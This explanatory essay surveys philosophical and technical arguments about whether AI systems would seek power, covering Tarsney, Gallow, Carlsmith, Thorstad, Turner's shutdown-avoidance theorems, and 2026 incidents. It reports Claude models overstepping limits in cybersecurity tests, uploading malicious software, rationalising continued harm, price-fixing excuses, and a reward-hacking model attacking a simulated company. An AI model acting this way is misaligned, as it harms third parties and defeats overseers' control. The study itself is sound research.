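If tea and coffee swap names, the single lottery becomes the first lottery in the two-lottery option, so that option confers more power by permuted inclusion. Yet a random agent is no more likely to choose it. Agents that prefer tea take the single lottery, agents that prefer coffee take the other option, and the two preferences are equally likely. The extra lottery helps only agents that would have chosen that option anyway. Permuted interiority is demanding enough to avoid this problem.

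Tarsney argues that these results partly vindicate Bostrom's list. A destroyed agent can affect nothing, and a surviving one could usually get the same result by doing nothing, so survival almost always offers more options. Free information never removes a lottery from the agent's options, because the agent can ignore it. Money and energy may widen an agent's range of options in every direction. But he admits that these arguments involve some idealisation, and that inclusion and interiority will rarely if ever rank the options of a real agent, since most choices close off some possibilities.

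### Comparing different kinds of power

A measure that ranked every position would be more useful, but Tarsney proves that no complete ranking can always predict which of two positions a random agent is more likely to choose. Take four possible outcomes and two options:

- Exclude: the agent rules out one outcome, and the other three have a probability of 1/3 each.
- Boost: the agent raises one outcome to a probability of 1/2, and the other three have a probability of 1/6 each.

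An easily pleased agent gives three of the outcomes a utility of 1 and the fourth 0. Excluding the bad outcome gives it an expected utility of 1, while boosting a good one gives it 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/6 = 5/6, so it prefers to exclude. A hard-to-please agent gives one outcome a utility of 1 and the others 0. Excluding a bad outcome gives it 1/3 and boosting the good one gives it 1/2, so it prefers to boost. Tarsney's conditions allow a distribution in which nearly all agents are very similar to the first, and another in which nearly all are very similar to the second. A measure of power that ranked either option higher would therefore give the wrong prediction for one of these distributions.

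Gallow's conditions rule out both distributions, because reversing an easily pleased agent's preferences produces a hard-to-please agent, and he treats the two as equally probable. Adding his conditions here would make the agent equally likely to exclude and to boost. But it is not obvious that ignorance of an agent's goals justifies assuming that it is as likely to be hard to please as easy to please.

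Absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, avoids the problem because it gives both agents an expected utility of 1, the maximum. Nearly absolute power is nearly as good. Suppose an agent can give any outcome it chooses a probability of 97 percent, leaving 1 percent for each of the others. The hard-to-please agent then gets 0.97, far more than the 0.5 it could get by boosting, and the easily pleased agent gets 0.99, slightly less than the 1 it could get by excluding.

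Tarsney therefore expects near-absolute power to tempt most agents unless they can already expect a very good outcome without it, or would have to risk or give up a lot to seek it. In a world with many rivals, seeking power usually carries great risks and means giving up other things, such as a quiet private life.

An agent can have power in this sense without reducing anyone else's. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that any of them could get any toppings just by suggesting them, so each has absolute power over the pizza. Power becomes at least partly competitive when agents want different things and will not give way. Tarsney leaves open exactly when an agent would have reason to disempower others.

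### Whether the route is part of the outcome

Gallow and Tarsney also disagree about what counts as an outcome. Gallow's worlds include the agent's own choices, so two different acts can never lead to the same world. Tarsney lets different paths end in the same outcome, and his agents do not care which path they took.

In the drinks machine example, counting tea from the small machine and tea from the large one as separate outcomes gives five outcomes, three of which require the large machine. A random agent then chooses the large machine with probability 3/5 instead of 2/3. The change is greater when one machine picks the drink at random and the other lets the agent choose. On Tarsney's assumptions, the agent is almost certain to want to choose. On Gallow's, with normally distributed desires, the probability is about 81 percent, because some agents would rather have the machine pick.

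Gallow includes the route because real agents can care about it. An agent that loves calculating the digits of pi might have the chance to take a break and turn human beings into something more useful. Any estimate of how likely it is to do so should allow for the possibility that it would rather keep calculating. The orthogonality thesis allows for such a desire.

Tarsney concedes that if agents can have preferences about their own actions, no goal is absolutely convergent, since an agent might be arbitrarily averse to seeking power. But someone who knows nothing about the agent's goals has no more reason to expect an aversion to power than an attraction to it. Tarsney therefore thinks, but does not prove, that random agents might still favour power on balance. The drinks examples fit this suggestion, because including the route makes the bias smaller without removing it.

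Gallow values each complete history separately, so two different ways of making the same paperclips will almost certainly have different values, and an agent that cares only about the number of paperclips has zero probability. Bostrom's argument, however, is about agents of that kind, which care about a result and will use any means to achieve it. Tarsney's agents are all of that kind, which seems too strong in the other direction. If outcomes include how they were reached, absolute power may not even be possible, since an agent that seizes power cannot also bring about a history in which it never did.

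### The charge of triviality

Gallow argues that some definitions of power make its usefulness true by definition. If power is the ability to pursue one's ends effectively and without drawbacks, then it is useful to have. But birthday candles and the ability to dance the Macarena are also useful in this sense if they have no drawbacks, and nobody concludes that superintelligent machines will dance the Macarena. Defining power as having more options avoids the tautology, but then power is not always useful, because choosing among more options takes more effort and other people may resent whoever has them.

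Tarsney replies that his notions of power do not depend on the agent's ends. He agrees that his results about inclusion and interiority are elementary, but thinks they are informative. They cover more specific goals such as survival, and they imply that agents may give something up or run a risk to gain power.

This reply works better for interiority than for inclusion. Free birthday candles that an agent can ignore never reduce the lotteries available to it and may add a few, so they can count as power in the inclusion sense, though not in the interiority sense, because they do not help with every possible goal. But it is much harder to show that resources, or anything else an AI might acquire, meet the interiority test than the inclusion test.

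### Doubts about random goals

One reader of Gallow's draft *Instrumental Convergence?* (2023) objected online that more control over the future is very valuable for the vast majority of random goals, so most agents would start by improving their technology or gaining resources and use the extra power later. Gallow replied that more plans begin with steps that open up choices, which biases agents towards those steps, but such plans also leave more to chance, which biases agents against them. He did not know which bias was stronger.

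The reader replied that Gallow's result about even odds concerns complete plans, whereas the convergence thesis concerns early steps such as improving technology. Any two plans might be equally likely to be the better one even if nearly all the best plans began with better technology. To illustrate this, the reader described an environment without either bias, where there is no chance and better technology makes the agent's actions more effective without adding new ones. The reader still expected most agents to improve their technology first. That doesn't follow on Gallow's assumptions, at least if all values come from the same distribution, because every complete history is then equally likely to be the favourite.

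An agent with random goals can have reason to prefer better technology if it values similar outcomes similarly. Suppose an agent can set a dial to 49, 50 or 51 with its present technology, and to 0, 50 or 100 with better technology. If the values of all five settings are independent, both sets are equally likely to contain the best one. If instead 49, 50 and 51 are equally good and the values of 0, 50 and 100 are independent, the better technology offers a strictly better setting with probability 2/3 and is never worse.

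Another reader rejected Gallow's independence condition because an agent that likes one world will probably like others that closely resemble it. Tarsney doesn't assume independence, but his condition about swapping utilities has a similar effect. It makes 49 and 50 no more likely to have similar values than 0 and 100.

The same reader doubted that the idea of "most goals" makes sense, because there are infinitely many possible goals and different probability distributions over them give different answers. The reader thought the only distribution that isn't arbitrary is the one produced by the way developers actually train AI systems. Gallow told a different commenter that he had used the most natural distribution he could think of, to be charitable to the convergence thesis, and would like to hear of a better one. This is a fair challenge to anyone who claims that most goals favour seeking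 power. But the orthogonality thesis does not itself supply a distribution, since it is a claim about which agents are possible.

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne think it is unsettled how strong convergence arguments are, and suggest strengthening them by assuming more about the environment AI systems will face. If people constantly destroyed AI systems to replace them with better models, took what they produced and frustrated most of their goals, the systems' desire for survival or power would be more likely to lead to catastrophe.

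## Whether real AI systems would seek catastrophic power

Developers train AI systems to do useful work rather than choosing their goals at random. The most detailed recent defences of the argument for catastrophe are based on this fact. According to them, training is likely to leave some systems with goals for which the benefits of power outweigh the drawbacks.

### Carlsmith's argument

Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, makes six claims about the period up to 2070, each conditional on the ones before it:

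1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy or persuasion. These systems will make plans and understand what gaining power would allow them to do.
2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. It will be much harder to build such systems so that they would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy.
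4. Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways and do enormous damage, say more than a trillion dollars' worth.
5. Some of this power-seeking will permanently disempower almost all of humanity.
6. That will be an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith first put the probability of all six at about 5 percent, then raised it to more than 10 percent in 2022. A revised version of the argument appeared in a 2025 book. The argument does not require a single AI to dominate the world or AI abilities to improve very suddenly, and Carlsmith tries not to assume that AI systems maximise utility.

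Carlsmith's convergence thesis is also narrower than Bostrom's. It covers only advanced systems that plan strategically in pursuit of problematic goals, and it makes the empirical claim that by default such a system would seek unintended power in some of the situations it could face. An AI that runs an electricity grid might supply only town A during a storm when its designers wanted it to supply town B as well. That could do a lot of harm, but it would not threaten humanity's future unless the AI also did something like hacking into other computers or resisting attempts to remove it from the grid.

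Gallow points out that most people, himself included, are not trying to become billionaires. Carlsmith replies that starting a billion-dollar company is rarely worth the effort, but most people would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. People seek little power partly because their rivals are about as capable as they are, and partly because laws and social pressure restrain them. An AI far more capable than everyone around it might be able to gain power with little effort.

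Ethics also restrains people, as Carlsmith acknowledges. Crossing the street harms nobody, but the AI in the argument has to disempower everybody, and an agent that cared about people would count that harm as a reason against doing so.

Carlsmith therefore needs only some deployed systems, rather than a wide range of intelligent agents, to care too little about people, so his argument could survive even if Catastrophic Goal Pursuit fails. Thorstad thinks the two claims are connected, because a leading reason to expect alignment to be difficult is that it is hard to find useful goals for which power would not be valuable. A handful of badly behaved systems might also fail to overpower everyone else, including better-behaved AI systems, and Carlsmith makes full disempowerment a separate premise.

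Carlsmith also notes that training, which will presumably punish any power-seeking that developers can observe, might teach systems never to consider such plans. He suspects that this would be a "delicate dance", since these systems would understand the world well enough to see that power would help them.

### The argument from misalignment

Leonard Dung argues that developers could accidentally give AI systems dangerous goals, as do Richard Ngo and Adam Bales in a joint chapter. One possible cause is a flawed reward. Nobody can write down everything they care about, so developers often reward a system for something easier to specify. Thorstad describes an agent that was rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see and learned to put a bucket over its head.

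Goals can also generalise badly even when the reward is right. One agent learned to open chests with keys but also came to value the keys, and where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. Carlsmith compares this with human evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes but produced people who want sex and status and use contraception. A capable system with bad goals might also hide them from its developers.

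Thorstad calls the resulting case the argument from misalignment. Its first premise is that people will soon deploy many misaligned agents, meaning agents whose goals are undesirable from a human point of view. Its second premise is that such agents would be likely to seek power to a catastrophic degree. He finds the first premise unsurprising if slight misalignment counts. An AI that placed a little too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but would give no one reason to fear for humanity. For the second premise to hold, the agents must greatly underrate the badness of disempowering people, or value something else enough to outweigh it.

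Thorstad doubts that flawed rewards would produce agents like that. The AI researcher Stuart Russell imagines telling a superintelligence to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it gives every living person tumours to test treatments. Thorstad gave the same goal to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model already far from the best available, and asked if it would do this. It said it would not, because its goal would be to save lives and eradicate suffering. Thorstad also argues that systems' goals go less badly wrong as the systems become more capable and encounter more varied environments.

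But an AI can understand what people want without wanting it too, as Carlsmith had already pointed out in 2021. A system that learned to obtain bananas in a world full of people might understand human wishes very well, and behave well when people gave it bananas for doing so, while still caring only about bananas. In an earlier version of *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) distinguishes moral understanding from moral motivation and says that anyone who expects superintelligent agents to lack the motivation must argue for that view. That is fair, but a chatbot's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence that such agents will have it.

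### Recklessness in 2026

AI systems that have a difficult task and some freedom to act provide better evidence. In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops Claude, assessed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told to retrieve a piece of information from a fictional target. They were also told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

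Anthropic found two kinds of misalignment in the three incidents it studied closely. The models recklessly kept trying to solve the task even when this could do harm, and their reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let them continue. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was not. When Anthropic re-ran parts of the incident with clearer signs that the environment was real, the model mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

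The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, observed similar behaviour in a separate exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 exceeded the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations.

These findings are evidence against relying on moral understanding alone. In a business simulation, another model, Claude Fable 5, found excuses for fixing prices, a practice it had previously called unethical. Newer models did not always behave better. In a simulated version of the cybersecurity incidents, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, compared with 21 percent for the older Claude Opus 4.6 and 33 percent for the newer Mythos 5.1. Anthropic advises caution about the exact rates because an automated tester was trying to provoke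 bad behaviour.

Recklessness is different from seeking power, however. Mythos 5 did look for resources, for example when it tried to find money for a phone number that it needed to register an email address. The convergence thesis would lead us to expect this, but the model sought the money for its task, and Anthropic found no evidence of goals beyond that task or of attempts to evade oversight. The incidents therefore lend some support to Goal Pursuit and none to the claim that AI systems would seek enough power to disempower humanity. They do provide a mild example of an agent that gives too little weight to the harm it does to others, which the argument for catastrophe requires.

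It is hard to infer from this how a system would behave if it could take over. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment that shows up across many situations. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument on behalf of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low, but they credited this mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than to safeguards or training. Tarsney expects near-absolute power to tempt agents that would otherwise have little reason to seek power. If he is right, restraint in a system with no prospect of such power is weak evidence of how a system with that prospect would behave.

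### A theorem about keeping options open

Some researchers have tried to prove that AI systems would tend to seek power. Most of their theorems build on *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, which Alexander Turner and four colleagues published in 2021. In the paper's model, an agent moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward that depends on its current state. A state's power is, roughly, how well the agent could do from there on average, given uncertainty about what the rewards are.

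Suppose that there are three end states. One is shutdown, and the agent can choose between the other two, A and B, if it stays on. The rewards are 3, 2 and 1, in some order. There are six ways to assign these rewards to the three states, and shutdown gets the highest in two of them. So shutdown comes first a third of the time, and staying on is better the rest of the time. The average reward for shutting down is 2. An agent that stays on can take the better of A and B, which gives it an average of

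(2 + 3 + 3) / 3 ≈ 2.67.

With a hundred end states, shutdown would come first only one time in a hundred.

Turner and colleagues prove a more general result. Suppose that, after some states swap labels, everything the agent could do from state B is also possible from state A. Then, whatever rewards we start with, A has more power than B under at least as many reassignments of those rewards as B has more than A. Tarsney's permuted inclusion test uses the same kind of relabelling. Turner and colleagues also prove that moving towards more options is the best choice at least as often as moving towards fewer, if the agent cannot reach either set of options in any other way. That condition excludes many choices that the agent could later reverse, but a permanent shutdown can satisfy it.

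Thorstad's first objection is that avoiding shutdown is not the same as disempowering humanity. Resistance to shutdown answers people who think they could simply switch off a dangerous AI, but that reply assumes the AI is already pursuing dangerous goals. An AI might also resist shutdown to save the whales. Turner and colleagues conjecture that their agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they do not prove it. A defender of the argument for catastrophe could add that an AI has some reason to weaken anyone who might switch it off. How far it would go depends on what else it values and on whether a less drastic method, such as making itself too useful to switch off, would work as well.

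The next objection is that changing the options can reverse the result. Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move between but never leave. In each of them it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has six end states and the outside world has two, a random ranking puts a Dreamland state first

6 / (6 + 2) = 3/4

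of the time. If this result is a good guide to behaviour, developers can make AI systems safe by telling them about Dreamland. If it is not, because a sensible agent would see that the six states are nearly the same and value them alike, then counting states is a poor way to predict what agents will do. An agent that valued all six equally would in effect be ranking three options, and Dreamland would come first only a third of the time.

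A defender could count only the differences an agent is likely to care about. The outside world surely contains more of these than Dreamland. But that requires an assumption about what agents are likely to care about, and the theorem was supposed to work without one.

Thorstad's last objection is that reassigning an agent's rewards does not show what that agent, or others like it, will do. In his example, he can help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and he values these outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500. A crime is the best option in 18 of the 24 ways to assign those values to the four outcomes. This does not mean he had a three in four chance of becoming a criminal, because his upbringing and capacity to learn made some values far more likely than others. Thorstad thinks a superintelligent agent would need much less than perfect moral learning to conclude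 that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity.

### From possible goals to probable ones

Later theorems relax some of Turner and colleagues' assumptions. In 2022 Turner and Prasad Tadepalli showed that the result does not require an agent that always chooses the best option. It also holds, for example, for an agent that picks at random from all the options it considers good enough. The result depends on whether changing the agent's goal redirects its choices. Training can have the same property, if swapping the rewards would redirect the choices of the agent it produces. For most reward functions, such training would then tend to produce agents that keep their options open.

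This counters the view that only perfect maximisers would be dangerous, but it still counts reward functions without accounting for which ones developers are likely to use. Some kinds of training are also hard to redirect in this way. For example, a system that learns by imitating people will tend to do what people do, however many other options it has.

Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár came closer to Thorstad's question in 2023. They assumed that an agent learns one of the goals that fit the rewards it received in training, and showed that, under some simplifying assumptions, it is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. Their conclusion depends on how much those goals differ in new situations. Thorstad could reply that the goals need not differ much in the ways that matter, since someone who has learned not to rob old ladies does not need a separate lesson to learn not to blackmail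 them.

Both sides can accept the orthogonality thesis, since it is only the claim that a superintelligence with terrible goals is possible. A forecast requires an estimate of how probable such goals are, given how developers actually train AI systems. Thorstad objects that theorems which assume almost nothing about designers show, at most, that designers should use some judgement.

Anthropic's investigation suggests that this judgement matters a great deal. The company trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of which practised on exercises that taught it to respect limits, such as impossible tasks on which it earned a reward only for accepting failure. Anthropic released the version without the exercises, partly because employees found it much more usable, and now considers leaving them out a mistake. It later gave a partly trained copy of the model a wider range of these exercises. On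 a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased reasoning, this copy averaged about 2.8 and the released model about 4.1. In another experiment, Anthropic deliberately trained a Claude model to cheat for rewards. That model attacked a simulated company in 38 percent of runs, while eight ordinary models never did.

Counting possible goals would not have predicted these differences, which supports Thorstad. But Anthropic's testing before release did not reveal how badly Mythos 5 could behave, and the company chose the version that was more attractive to use. This is a small-scale example of what Carlsmith's third premise describes.

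### Thorstad's lessons for method and policy

Thorstad asks people who predict that AI will seek power to say what they mean by "power" and how seeking it would lead to catastrophe. Power in Turner's sense would be just as useful to an AI whose only goal was to benefit humanity. Thorstad also argues, following Gallow, that substantial predictions need substantial assumptions, so anyone who expects AI systems to seek power should defend specific claims about how those systems work, how well they learn values and what environments they train in.

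Governments have already begun to act on fears of existential risk from AI, and Thorstad thinks such strong concern needs an equally strong argument. Many longtermists, who hold that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, consider AI the leading existential risk of this century. Thorstad argues that if the case for that risk is weaker than they believe, work on poverty, global health or climate change becomes relatively more attractive.

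How much policy should change depends on how probable a catastrophe must be to justify precautions. Thorstad does not estimate that probability, and someone could accept all his criticisms and still think Carlsmith's figure of 10 percent is about right.
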